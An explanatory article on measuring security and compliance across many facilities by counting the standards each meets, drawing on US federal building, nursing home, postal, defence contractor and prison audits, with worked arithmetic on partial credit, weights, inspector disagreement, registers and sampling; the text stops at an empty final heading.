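# Auditing Security and Compliance Across Many Sites by Counting the Standards Each Site Meets

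## What a per-facility audit count is

A per-facility audit count is the number of required standards that an auditor finds one site to meet. Organisations that oversee many sites, such as government offices, hospitals, nursing homes or prisons, use these counts because describing several thousand buildings one at a time is impractical. An inspector checks each site against a list of requirements and marks which ones it meets, and the organisation adds up the marks. The public often sees only a single figure, such as the percentage of sites with problems. Governments that want to check security at AI data centres would need a similar method.

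### The terms

A *site*, or facility, is one physical place that auditors treat as a unit, and somebody has to decide where it ends. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, put the number of civilian federal buildings at about 113,000 in *Federal Facility Security* (2017) and acknowledged that one facility may include several buildings. US security standards apply to stand-alone buildings, whole federal campuses and, in some cases, individual facilities on a campus, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers*. A hospital campus with nine buildings can therefore count as one site or nine, and a hole in its outer fence can be counted once or once for each building.

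A *standard* is one written requirement that an auditor can judge met or not met at a site, such as emergency backup power for lighting. A *deficiency* is an auditor's recorded finding that a site does not meet a standard. Repeated lapses can count as one deficiency. In *Most Nursing Homes Throughout the United States Do Not Have Adequate...* (2026), auditors from the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) recorded one deficiency if a nursing home lacked records of its monthly emergency generator tests, however many months were missing.

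The *register* is the list of sites that the auditor knows of and may visit. *Coverage* is the share of all existing sites that the audit examined. If the register omits sites, visiting every site on it doesn't give full coverage. For example, if 100 sites exist and the register lists 90, visiting all 90 gives 90% coverage. A register can also include sites that have closed. Two of the 100 nursing homes that HHS OIG drew for its audit had closed.

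### The table behind the count

The results of any audit of this kind can be laid out as a table with one row per site and one column per standard. Each cell is marked met, not met, not applicable or not examined. The per-facility count is the number of "met" entries in a site's row.

Auditors use "not applicable" because sites differ. Parking barriers make little sense for a small recruiting office in a shopping centre, and the chart of federal security standards in GAO's *Building Security* marks them not applicable at the two lowest of five security levels. Auditors use "not examined" when they lack the time, access or opportunity to check a standard. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), undercover investigators carried a prohibited blade into all 30 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical facilities they visited, but they tried to enter nonpublic rooms only at the 16 where they saw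 a chance. The other 14 facilities have blank cells in the column for that second test, and a blank is neither a pass nor a failure.

An invented programme makes the arithmetic easier to follow. An agency runs 40 sites, all of them on its register, and has a list of 25 standards, so the full table has 1,000 cells. An auditor visits ten of the sites and comes back with these results:

| Site | Not applicable | Applicable | Met | Not met | Not examined |
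|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 22 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 14 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 18 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 22 | 4 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 29 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 1 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 38 | 2 | 23 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| All ten | 30 | 220 | 168 | 42 | 10 |

Sites 7, 18 and 22 all have a per-facility count of 17, but their audit results differ. Site 22 meets 17 of the 21 standards that apply to it, and the auditor checked every one. Site 18 meets 17 of 25, with five known failures and three standards that nobody checked. Site 29 has a count of only 16, yet it meets every standard that applies to it. Ranking the sites by count alone, without the number of applicable standards, would put site 29 behind site 18.

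### Four numbers to ask for

Before trusting a headline drawn from such a table, a reader needs to know how many sites exist, how many the auditor examined, how many standards applied at those sites, and how many of those standards the sites met. In the invented programme, these numbers are 40, 10, 220 and 168.

Those four numbers and the ten unexamined cells can produce several different percentages from the same audit. The ten sites met 80% of the standards that the auditor judged (168 of 210). They met 76% of the standards that applied (168 of 220), which treats every unexamined standard as a failure. Dividing by all 250 cells in the visited rows gives 67%, which is a mistake because it counts standards that don't apply to a site as failures. Only two of the ten sites, 3 and 29, have a clean record, so "80% of sites fail" is also accurate. None of these figures describes the other 30 sites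 unless the auditor chose the ten in a way that allows projection.

Audits often report only some of the four numbers. In the generator audit, HHS OIG reported that 15,115 nursing homes took part in the Medicare or Medicaid programmes, that it had sampled 100, and that 72 of those had at least one deficiency. Because the sample was random, the auditors could estimate that 73% of homes nationwide had inadequate or unreliable emergency power. The count of 72 doesn't show how serious each home's problems were, because a home with a gap in its test log counts the same as a home with no generator. The auditors recorded 119 deficiencies in all: 71 in generator maintenance, 38 in the circuits that the generators powered, and 10 for generators at least 40 years old.

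The summary of an earlier Pennsylvania audit by the same office omits the third number, the total of requirements that applied. HHS OIG visited 20 of the state's 701 nursing homes in 2022 and found 586 deficiencies, of which 220 concerned fire and life safety, 288 emergency preparedness and 78 infection control. That is about 29 per home, against 1.2 per home in the generator audit. The two rates don't show how Pennsylvania's homes compare with the nation's, because the Pennsylvania auditors checked a much broader set of requirements and chose the 20 homes partly for their record of serious problems. Without the total, a reader also cannot tell whether a typical home failed a tenth of the requirements or half of them.

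Two correct headlines can differ just as much when no numbers are missing. In November 2026 GAO published a review of 21 federal agencies against five requirements for data centres, which MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026) summarised. No agency had fully addressed every requirement that applied to it. Ten agencies had fully addressed agency-level decision-making, ten automated monitoring, two availability and four security. The fifth requirement, on energy and water use, applied only to the five agencies with new centres, and all five had partially addressed it. If the other four requirements applied to all 21 agencies, there were 89 applicable pairs of agency and requirement, of which 26, or 29%, were fully addressed. The same table therefore gives both "none of 21" and "29%". Each agency has one row however many data centres it runs, so the table cannot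 show which building has the problem.

### Who counts, and why

Several kinds of organisation produce these figures:

- Inspectors general audit the department they belong to, while GAO audits across the US government and reports to Congress.
- Prison and detention inspectors check places of custody against written rules on safety, health care and treatment.
- Accreditation bodies such as the Joint Commission set standards that hospitals must meet to earn or keep a recognised status.
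- Treaty inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency check what states have declared about their own sites.

Organizations count partly to compare sites. A headquarters that holds every site to one list can see which sites lag and send money or staff there. It also has to share the results so that lagging sites can act on them. VA tracks whether each of its 18 regions meets a goal for closing security gaps in its building plans. According to GAO, two regions missed the goal in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and took no action because headquarters had not told them they were missing it.

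Counts also let an overseer track the same sites over time, but only while the standards stay in place. The government's five data centre requirements lapsed on September 30, 2026, MeriTalk reported, so GAO won't follow its third review with a fourth that could show whether the agencies improved.

The third use is reporting to a legislature, which wants a short summary. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) gives Congress a typical set of totals for the agency that oversees security at contractors cleared for classified work: over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, over 800 violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities. These totals are a fair measure of workload, but calculating a compliance rate would require the number of sites and the number of standards. The counts of reviews and violations can't substitute for either.

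### Where the US standards for federal buildings came from

The best-documented American case of building such a system from nothing began after a bomb destroyed much of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City on April 19, 1995. The next day, President Clinton told the Department of Justice to assess how vulnerable federal office buildings were. The resulting study, *Vulnerability Assessment of Federal Facilities* (1995), reported that the government had no common security standards for its buildings and no central database of the protections they had.

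The US Marshals Service, which coordinated the work, had sixty days, so it wrote the standards and surveyed the buildings at the same time. One committee produced 52 minimum standards for the perimeter, the entrances, the interior and security planning. It also sorted buildings into five levels, from Level I (ten or fewer federal employees) to Level V (such as the Pentagon). The Murrah building belonged in Level IV. A second committee sent deputy marshals and specialists from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord, to about 1,330 office buildings with a questionnaire and got back 1,239 usable surveys.

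The U.S. Department of Justice reported the share of buildings that met each standard. Of 347 Level IV buildings, 15% x-rayed incoming mail and packages as the new standards recommended, 46% had adequate parking controls, and about 26% had adequate identification systems for staff and visitors. Of 497 Level II buildings, 21% met the identification standard for their level. These figures helped show where money should go, but a reader cannot tell from them how many standards any one building met.

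The survey covered 1,239 of 1,330 ordinary GSA office buildings, or 93%. Those 1,330 buildings held about 750,000 of roughly two million federal civilian employees. The survey left out post offices, laboratories, national parks, nuclear sites, very small offices and agencies that managed their own property. The department called its sample "large and representative", but it was representative only of ordinary federal office buildings. The department itself noted that many of the excluded places either had heavy security already or needed separate treatment.

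The study appeared on June 28, 1995. The same day, Clinton (1995), in *Memorandum on Upgrading Security at Federal Facilities*, ordered agencies to bring each federal facility up to the minimum standards for its level "where feasible". The study also recommended a permanent body to look after the standards, and Clinton created the Interagency Security Committee (ISC) for this purpose by executive order on October 19, 1995. The ISC now has 24 primary and 42 associate members, according to CISA's *About Interagency Security Committee*, and the Department of Homeland Security chairs it.

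Executive Order 14111, *Interagency Security Committee* (2023), replaced the committee's original order and set out its present job. The ISC writes security standards for federal buildings in the United States that civilian staff or contractors regularly occupy for nonmilitary work, and it helps to build a central security database of those buildings. The Secretary of Homeland Security monitors compliance through benchmarks, periodic reports from agencies and checks on a risk-based selection of those reports. Every two years, a summary goes to the White House budget office and the president's national security adviser. Agencies can stay outside the system where intelligence officials judge that compliance would endanger sources or methods, so some rows of the national table may be intentionally empty.

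The standards have also changed. The ISC has had a risk management standard since 2013 and last updated it in July 2024. Each building still gets a security level from I to V and a baseline set of protections, but its managers then assess the threats to that building and adjust the protections to fit. Two buildings at the same level can therefore have different required protections.

The Interagency Security Committee's *Compliance Policy and Compliance Benchmarks* (2025) is the form agencies use to turn this information into numbers. Every year, agencies answer a set of questions for each facility they own or lease, mostly on five-step scales from "never" to "always" or from "not started" to "complete". Some questions also allow "N/A". Each agency also answers an agency-wide question about whether it keeps a current list of the buildings it occupies (the register).

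The answers are mainly about process: whether managers assessed the risks on time, recorded the risks they chose to accept, and received the results of security tests. The Interagency Security Committee (ISC) states that the benchmarks do not assess individual protections such as a particular camera or barrier. VA's record suggests that this leaves out a lot. Its assessors used an ISC-compliant tool and identified 3,609 vulnerabilities at medical facilities between fiscal year 2023 and March 2025, but GAO found that VA had not documented whether it would act on more than 80% of the resulting recommendations. In the same review, GAO investigators carried a blade into all 30 facilities they tested.

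## Deciding which standards apply and when one is met

Before an auditor can assess a site, someone has to decide which standards apply to it. For US federal buildings, that depends on risk. A building has to meet more and stricter standards if it is more likely to be attacked or if its loss would do more damage.

### From a risk level to a list of standards

*The Risk Management Process* (ISC, 2024) explains how to set the level. The people responsible for a building give it 1 to 4 points on each of five factors and add up the points. The table shows what earns the lowest and highest scores, along with the points for an invented post office in a high-crime area, which has 15 staff, 8,000 square feet and a sign over the door.

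| Factor | 1 point | 4 points | Post office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | Local administrative or service work | National leadership, defence or intelligence work | 1 |
| Symbolism | Nothing marks it as a government building | A national symbol or popular tourist destination | 2 |
| Population | Fewer than 100 people | More than 750 people, or any child-care centre | 1 |
| Size | Up to 10,000 square feet | More than 250,000 square feet | 1 |
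| Threat to tenants | Little public contact, very low crime | High-crime area, or adversarial dealings with the public | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 20 | 9 |

A total of 5 to 7 puts a building at Level I, 8 to 12 at Level II, 13 to 17 at Level III and 18 to 20 at Level IV, so the post office is at Level II. Managers can move a building up or down one level for circumstances that the factors don't cover, such as a short period of occupancy, if they document the reason.

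The five factors have equal weight, so a building with the maximum on one and the minimum on the other four gets 8 points, which puts it in Level II. The ISC illustrates the problem with a small research laboratory that may be the only one in the country doing vital work on disease. Agencies can use their own judgement to place such a building in Level V.

The ISC shares the baseline list of protections for each level only with officials who need it. The baseline applies until security specialists assess the building and work out how much protection it needs against each kind of event, which may be more or less than the baseline. For instance, if the risk of someone putting a hazardous substance into the ventilation is high, the building may need its air intakes on the roof. If the risk is one level lower, cameras and guard patrols watching ground-level intakes are enough. Specialists repeat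 the assessment every five years at Levels I and II and every three years at higher levels.

The level therefore sets the denominator of the site's score. A building that meets 18 standards scores 90% if its level requires 20 and 60% if its level requires 30. An agency that sets its levels too low will report better compliance without improving security at any site.

The US Postal Service's levels barely separate its sites. The Postal Inspection Service sets security rules for post offices and mail plants. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Inspection Service’s Oversight of Facility Security and Access Control* (2022), it sorted these facilities into three tiers using only mission criticality, which is one of the ISC's six factors if the one-level adjustment is counted as the sixth. In March 2022, Tier 1 had 18 facilities, Tier 2 had 268 and Tier 3, the lowest,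 had 31,660. Managers of the Tier 3 facilities, 99% of the total, all used the same short survey to check their sites.

The Inspection Service's survey software gave each facility a risk score based on crime in the surrounding area, but the score had no effect on the facility's tier. Some Tier 3 facilities with moderate to significant crime risk got the short survey, while some low-risk facilities in the higher tiers got the strict one.

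Postal management replied that its process exceeded the ISC standard, partly because every facility is surveyed every year. Annual surveys are frequent, but checking a facility against the wrong list of standards still gives the wrong count. Most post offices may belong near the bottom of the ISC's scale, since many are small, but this was unknown because management acknowledged that no postal facility had gone through the ISC's scoring.

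The inspector general's website now lists the recommendation to use all six factors as closed, but the number of facilities in each tier had hardly changed by August 2025. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of the Vulnerability Risk Assessment Tool Process* (2026) reports 16 facilities in the highest tier that month, 231 in the middle tier and 30,687, or 99%, in the lowest.

### Partial credit

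Once the list of standards is fixed, the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether a site meets each one. The simplest rule has two outcomes, met and not met, but it causes trouble whenever a site has done only part of the work.

For *Federal Building Security* (2018), GSA officials told GAO how many GSA buildings met federal requirements for electronic door systems that read and verify employees' identity cards. Of about 340 buildings that were not courthouses, 70 met the requirements and another 90 met them in part, for example by using the right cards. The other 180 or so did not meet them.

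If only full compliance counts, the rate is 21% (70 of 340 buildings). Counting partial compliance as well raises it to 47% (160 of 340), and giving each partly compliant building half a point makes it 34%. All three figures are correct, but they give quite different pictures of federal doors. Auditors would do best to publish the number of buildings that comply fully (70), partly (90) and not at all (180), and let readers combine them.

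The count also left out roughly 360 courthouses, for which GSA was still writing a plan, and about 8,000 leased buildings, where GSA did not track the door systems. GAO recommended that the White House budget office establish a government-wide baseline and, as of May 2026, still listed the recommendation as open. GSA's inspector general looked at door systems again in 2026 but blacked out the results in the public report.

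A site can also stop meeting a standard without changing anything, because the standard itself can change. None of the Environmental Protection Agency's 72 facilities adhered to the latest requirements in 2018. Agency officials told GAO that the agency had bought approved equipment in the past, but the requirements had since changed. An auditor should therefore state which version of a standard the marks refer to.

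### Not applicable

An auditor can leave a standard that doesn't apply out of the denominator or count it as met. The US Department of Defense does the second when it scores contractors' computer security, under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. (CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the programme that checks whether contractors protect sensitive information.)

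Whether inapplicable standards are left out or counted as met makes a modest difference at most sites. Site 14 in the invented programme met 15 of the 17 standards that applied to it, and eight more did not apply. Leaving out the eight gives 88%, and counting them as met gives 92%. The gap grows with the number of inapplicable standards, so counting them as met favours small, simple sites.

The worst option is to have no proper way to record that a standard doesn't apply. In the postal survey, any protection on the standard list that a facility lacked counted as a deficiency, even if it wasn't relevant there. The USPS Office of Inspector General found 69 deficiencies that facility managers had explained as "Not required". They had marked 49 as "Resolved" and 20 as "No Action Required". A headquarters official counting resolved deficiencies would have credited those sites with 49 repairs that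 probably never happened.

### Accepted risk

A site's managers sometimes decide not to add a protection they know is missing. The ISC allows this if they document the reason, the alternatives they considered and any future chance to fix the problem, and tell headquarters. They can't go below the minimum protections for Level I.

Suppose that site 22, which met 17 of its 21 applicable standards, had formally accepted the risk on three of the four it failed. Its rate would be 81% if accepted risks count as not met, 95% if they count as met, and 94% if those three standards are excluded from the denominator.

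Cost is often the reason for accepting a risk. In federal buildings with several tenants, a committee of the tenant agencies votes on which protections to fund. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Is Not Consistently Addressing Deficient Security Fixtures at GSA-Controlled Facilities* (2026) traced deficiencies to committees that had voted against paying for repairs, "thereby accepting the risks". If accepted risks counted as met, a building's score would rise whenever its committee voted not to fund a repair, so it seems better to list them in a separate column. Agencies' yearly answers to the ISC about accepted risks are mostly unverified.

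Under Department of Defense rules, an assessor marks a protection "not met" if the contractor hasn't finished putting it in place, even with a dated plan to finish it. If a temporary problem disrupts a protection that was already in place, the assessor marks it as met, provided the contractor is making documented progress on a repair. Lasting exceptions, such as a specialised machine that can't run the required software, also count as met if the contractor's security plan describes them, so a contractor with several such exceptions could still get a perfect score.

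### Weights and mandatory items

Some standards matter much more than others, and the defence score is a good example of how to account for this. It covers 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The audited unit is a contractor's computer system, which may be at one site or several, but the arithmetic would be the same for a building.

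A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives the reasoning behind the weights:

- A failure costs 5 points if it could let an attacker exploit the network or take large amounts of data. One example is failing to limit access to authorised users.
- It costs 3 points if the effect is specific and confined, such as leaving data unencrypted on a mobile device.
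- It costs 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect, such as reusing an old user name too soon.

The regulation deducts 5 points for each of 42 requirements a contractor fails to meet and 3 points for each of 14 others. For two more, the contractor loses 5 points if it has done nothing and 3 if it has done part of the job. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity besides a password. A contractor that uses it only for remote and privileged users loses 3 points. The other is encryption, where a contractor loses 3 points if its encryption works but lacks the required federal validation. No other requirement earns partial credit, so the assessor scores a roll-out that is 75% complete as not implemented.

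That leaves 52 requirements. One of them, a written system security plan, has no point value because without it the assessment cannot go ahead at all. The other 51 cost 1 point each. The most a contractor can lose is therefore

44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 220 + 42 + 51 = 313,

and the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025) gives the same range, −203 to 110, and a minimum passing score of 88.

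Now take two invented sites, each with one computer system and a security plan. Both meet 88 of the 110 requirements, or 80%.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 88 | 88 |
| 1-point requirements missed | 22 | 0 |
| 5-point requirements missed | 0 | 22 |
| Points lost | 22 | 110 |
| Score | 88 | 0 |

Site A just reaches the passing score and site B gets zero. A raw count can even put two sites in the wrong order. A site that misses only five requirements, each worth 5 points, meets 105 of the 110 but scores 85, which is below the passing score that site A reaches.

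A site must meet the mandatory items as well as reach the minimum score. A contractor can pass conditionally with some requirements still open, but according to Ancitus, an unofficial study guide to the certification, each open one must be worth no more than 1 point. The only exception is the partial case for encryption. A site that fails to limit access to authorised users but meets every other requirement scores 105, far above the minimum of 88, and still can't pass until it fixes the problem.

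This hurdle makes up for a weakness in any system that adds up points. The Department of Defense notes that failing to limit access to authorised users makes all the other access-control requirements ineffective. A site that fails this requirement loses 5 points but keeps its credit for the others, which no longer protect much. No set of fixed weights can fully solve this, because the value of one protection depends on whether another is working.

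Weights also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose them, and a site can raise its score by fixing whichever items earn the most points for the least money. An auditor who uses weights should therefore publish the raw marks as well.

### Prison audits: exceeded, met and not met

US prison audits under the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 do not weight the standards. The Department of Justice set them in *National Standards to Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), and an auditor visits each participating prison or jail once every three years. For each standard, the auditor decides whether the facility exceeds it, meets it or does not meet it. The audit report gives the number of standards in each group.

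Suppose one prison's tally is 3 exceeded, 40 met and 2 not met. One standard requires enough staff and cameras to protect inmates, and another covers storing and publishing data about abuse. Failing either one adds 1 to "not met", so a reader who sees only the tally can't tell whether the prison has unsupervised housing units or a late annual report. The defence score would score these failures differently, but its single number wouldn't show which standards were failed, whereas a prison auditor has to write up each standard in a public report.

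"Exceeds" is an odd category for a compliance audit. It recognizes good work, but exceeding three standards does nothing for the inmates whom the two unmet standards should protect. The counts of standards exceeded, met and not met should stay separate, because an average that gives 2 points for exceeding a standard and 1 for meeting it would let the standards exceeded offset those not met.

The count also depends on when it is taken. A prison that fails a standard gets up to 180 days to correct the problem, and the auditor then issues a final determination. A final report can therefore show no unmet standards at a prison where the auditor found five on the day of the visit. Both counts are useful, but only the earlier one describes the conditions inmates lived in before anyone pointed out the problems.

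### How far inspectors differ

Prison auditors mark a standard as met if the facility complies "in all material ways", and people can disagree about what is material. Nursing homes are a good place to measure such disagreement because each US state employs its own inspectors to check homes against the same federal standards.

In *Nursing Homes* (2005), GAO reported that inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and about 54% in another. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in the quality of the homes, but we can't tell from these figures how much is due to some inspectors being stricter than others.

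A second GAO report, also called *Nursing Homes* (2008), used a better design. GAO analysed cases from fiscal years 2002 to 2007 in which federal inspectors had repeated a state's full inspection of a home within about two months. In about 15% of these cases, the state team had missed at least one deficiency of the most serious kinds, those involving actual harm or immediate danger to residents. In about 70%, it had missed at least one with the potential for more than minimal harm. Nine states missed serious deficiencies in a quarter or more of their cases, and seven missed none.

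So at least part of the difference between states comes from the inspectors. The result for any single state is less certain because small states had few pairs and a home can change in two months.

In *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, removed the time gap by sending two inspectors to the same school on the same day. Each judged separately whether the school was still good or needed a fuller inspection. They agreed at 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. This is encouraging, but with only two possible outcomes, some agreement happens by luck. If each inspector passed 80% of schools at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Inspectors judging a list of 25 standards could disagree on any of them.

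Differences in how strict inspectors are can reverse a ranking. Suppose a strict inspector notices 90% of real failures and a lenient one notices 50%. The strict inspector visits a site that truly fails 5 of 25 standards, records 4.5 failures on average, and reports a count of 20.5. The lenient inspector visits a site that truly fails 8, records 4 on average, and reports 21, so the worse site ranks higher. Averaging over many sites doesn't help if one region has all the lenient inspectors.

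### Reducing the differences

Joint visits are the quickest way to find out where inspectors disagree. Federal inspectors accompany some state nursing-home teams to watch and give feedback, although GAO has warned that state inspectors may work more carefully when observed. Joint visits work better if both inspectors mark every standard independently and compare afterwards. Ten joint visits with 25 standards give 250 pairs of marks. If 30 pairs disagree and 20 of those concern the same three standards, the wording of those three is probably the problem, and rewriting them will do more good than retraining every inspector.

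Written criteria settle recurring disputes in advance. Under the defence rules, a requirement is met only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective within it, and drafts don't count as evidence. For each objective a contractor fails, the assessor has to record why. The Department of Defense also addresses particular cases. For example, companies that ban wireless access often mark the wireless requirement "not applicable", and assessors should not deduct points for that if the company has a policy to stop anyone from turning wireless on by accident.

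The postal survey lacked such criteria. Its user guide didn't define the four statuses that managers could give a deficiency. In the 2022 audit, 1,010 explanations appeared more than once, and managers had filed 110 of them under more than one status. Whoever fills in the survey also decides whether a deficiency is high, medium or low priority, so comparisons of high-priority deficiencies between post offices depend partly on how each manager judges priority.

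Re-inspection catches errors that criteria can't prevent. For its 2026 audit, the USPS Office of Inspector General visited 12 facilities where the database listed 300 unresolved deficiencies. Managers had fixed 154 of them (51%), 74 were still in progress, and nobody could produce documents for the other 72. No rule required managers to update the database after fixing a problem. One small facility had recently reported no deficiencies, but the auditors found broken cameras and damaged fencing there. The auditors chose the 12 facilities by judgement, so the 51% can't be generalized to the 5,158 deficiencies listed as unresolved nationwide.

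An overseer who wants an error rate for the whole programme should choose sites at random for repeat visits, revisit them soon after the first inspection, and send a different inspector who hasn't seen the first marks. If second inspectors change 8% of the marks, a site's count of 20 out of 25 could easily have been 18 or 22, so a one-standard difference between sites in a ranking means very little.

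## Listing the sites and choosing which to visit

Auditors can visit only the sites on the register, so a mistake in it affects every later figure. The register's keeper has to decide what counts as a single entry, decide how large a site must be to be listed, and keep the list up to date.

### What goes on one line

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical factories to inspection. Factories often share ground, so the treaty needed a careful definition of a site. The text on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website defines a "plant site" as one or more plants that stand together under a single operator. A list of sites would therefore have one line for five production buildings under one management and two lines for two companies in the same industrial park.

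Leased space is easy to leave off a list of sites. The US Army runs a clinic in leased space in a shopping mall, and a register built from a list of military bases would omit that clinic. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Physical Security Controls at Department of Defense Medical Treatment Facilities* (2020) found that Army staff had never assessed the risk of intruders there, although department rules required an assessment.

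Most registers also have a size threshold, because a tiny site can cost nearly as much to visit as a large one. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects sites under the convention, scores factories that make organic chemicals not named in the treaty. The scoring table in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) starts at 200 tonnes a year. An owner can stay below a threshold like this by splitting production between sites. A company that makes 300 tonnes a year at one site is open to inspection, but it would avoid inspection by making 150 tonnes at each of two sites.

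### How a register falls behind

Each member state must update its list of chemical sites within 90 days after the end of each year. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states with something to declare had sent in their data for 2025, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For the 2024 data, 69 such states filed on time and 21, nearly a quarter, filed late. Kuwait's 2024 data arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

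The OPCW acknowledges that late declarations can keep sites from being selected for inspection, and that inaccurate ones send inspectors to sites that turn out not to be inspectable.

Even data that arrive on time are old when inspectors use them. OPCW chose its sites for 2022 on 5 November 2021 (*Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*, 2023), when the latest full year that states had declared was 2020. A factory that started production in January 2021 would first appear in the declarations due in March 2022, so inspectors could not select it until the 2023 round. To close this gap, an overseer could require sites to register before they open, as many licensing systems do.

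### Laboratories that nobody has fully counted

High-containment laboratories study germs that can spread through the air and cause serious or lethal infections. They work at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels. The United States registers some of them through the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers laboratories that handle germs and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous. Laboratories that work only with other germs don't have to register.

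GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that no reliable source existed for the national total, so it uses the register as a stand-in. The register listed 415 laboratories in 2004, 1,362 in 2008 and 1,495 in 2010. The White House science office disputed that there had been any expansion. The register's counts could not show whether there had been one, since registrations can rise when new laboratories open or when old ones start handling listed germs.

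Estimating the national risk of an accident requires knowing how many laboratories there are. GAO argued that even if each laboratory is quite safe, more laboratories mean a higher chance of an accident somewhere. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one that year is 34% with 415 laboratories and 78% with 1,495.

Here too, the share of the register an auditor covers depends on whether laboratories or organisations are counted. The 1,362 laboratories of 2008 belonged to a little over 240 organisations, an average of between five and six each. An auditor who visited the 24 largest organisations could report covering 10% of the organisations or perhaps 30% of the laboratories.

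GAO had recommended that the government name one body to work out how many laboratories the country needed and how many it had, but national security staff at the White House declined. GAO's testimony for fiscal year 2018, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, restated its finding that no federal agency knew how many existed. Part of the cause is that the United States, unlike the United Kingdom, had no law that would help the government track all such work, as the magazine The Scientist reported from GAO's 2009 study.

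### Estimating what a register leaves out

If an overseer can get a second list from an independent source, such as electricity accounts or delivery addresses, it can estimate how many sites are on neither list. Suppose the register has 90 sites, the second list has 60, and 54 sites are on both. The register includes 54 of the 60 sites on the second list, or 90%. If it includes the same share of all sites, the total is 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100, and the register lacks about ten. Six of those are on the second list, so about four are on neither.

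The estimate depends on the lists being independent. A small rented office with no electricity account of its own may be missing from both lists for the same reason, and then the true total is higher than 100. The total is much higher if somebody is hiding sites.

### Four ways to choose

| Method | Which sites the auditor visits | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Every site on the register | The whole register |
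| Random sample | Sites drawn by chance, each with a known probability | The whole register, within a margin of error |
| Risk-based draw | Sites drawn by chance, with better odds for riskier ones | The whole register, after reweighting |
| Judgement sample | Sites picked for stated reasons | The sites visited |

Auditing every site is often worse than auditing a sample, because the same staff have less time for each one. The US prison audits reach each facility only once every three years, and the Postal Service's yearly survey relies on forms that managers fill in.

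A random sample can give a good national figure from few visits. The generator audit found 72 of 100 nursing homes deficient. For a simple random sample with that result, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, which is precise enough to show that most homes had a problem. The margin would be nearly the same whether the register listed 15,000 homes or 150,000.

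Choosing sites by risk rating finds more failures if the ratings are reasonably accurate. Suppose 4 of 40 sites are failing, 10 are rated high-risk, and the auditor can make ten visits. Ten random visits have a 70% chance of including at least one failing site. If three of the failing sites are in the high-risk group, making six visits there and four among the other 30 sites raises the chance to 97%. If all four are in the low-risk group, the same plan has a 45% chance, and making all ten visits in the high-risk group would find no failing sites.

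The results need correcting before anyone projects them to all 40 sites. Suppose auditors find failures at three of the six high-risk sites they visit and at none of the four low-risk sites. The raw failure rate is 30% (3 of 10), but each high-risk visit represents 10/6 sites and each low-risk visit represents 7.5, so the estimate is 5 failing sites out of 40, or 12.5%. Four clean visits are also weak evidence about the 30 low-risk sites, since up to 14 of them could be failing without making that result very surprising.

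### The chance of finding a failing site

If there are N sites on the register, D of them are failing, and the auditor visits n at random, the chance of visiting at least one failing site is

1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no failing site. With 40 sites, 4 of them failing, and 10 visits, 254,186,856 of the 847,660,528 possible samples contain no failing site. That is 30%, so the chance of finding at least one failing site is 70%.

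This assumes that an inspector who visits a failing site always notices. If inspectors notice only half the time, the chance of finding nothing depends on how many failing sites are in the sample. The ten visits include no failing site 30% of the time, one 44%, two 21%, three 4% and all four 0.2%. The corresponding chances of finding nothing are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives a 58% chance of finding nothing, so the chance of finding something falls from 70% to 42%.

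| Visits (of 40 sites, 4 failing) | Inspector always notices | Inspector notices half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 23% |
| 10 | 70% | 42% |
| 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 40 | 100% | 94% |

Twenty careful visits do slightly better than forty careless ones, so an overseer with a fixed budget should find out how often its inspectors miss problems before paying for more visits.

A single failing site is much harder to find. With D = 1 the formula reduces to n/N, so ten visits have a 25% chance of finding it, and the auditor must visit 38 of the 40 sites for a 95% chance. If one bad site could do great damage, the auditor should visit every site instead of sampling.

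For large registers, the number of visits needed to find a failing site depends far more on the share of sites that fail than on the size of the register. If 10% of sites fail, 20 visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one failing site on a register of 40, and 29 visits are enough on a register of 4,000 or 40,000.

### What a clean result allows an auditor to say

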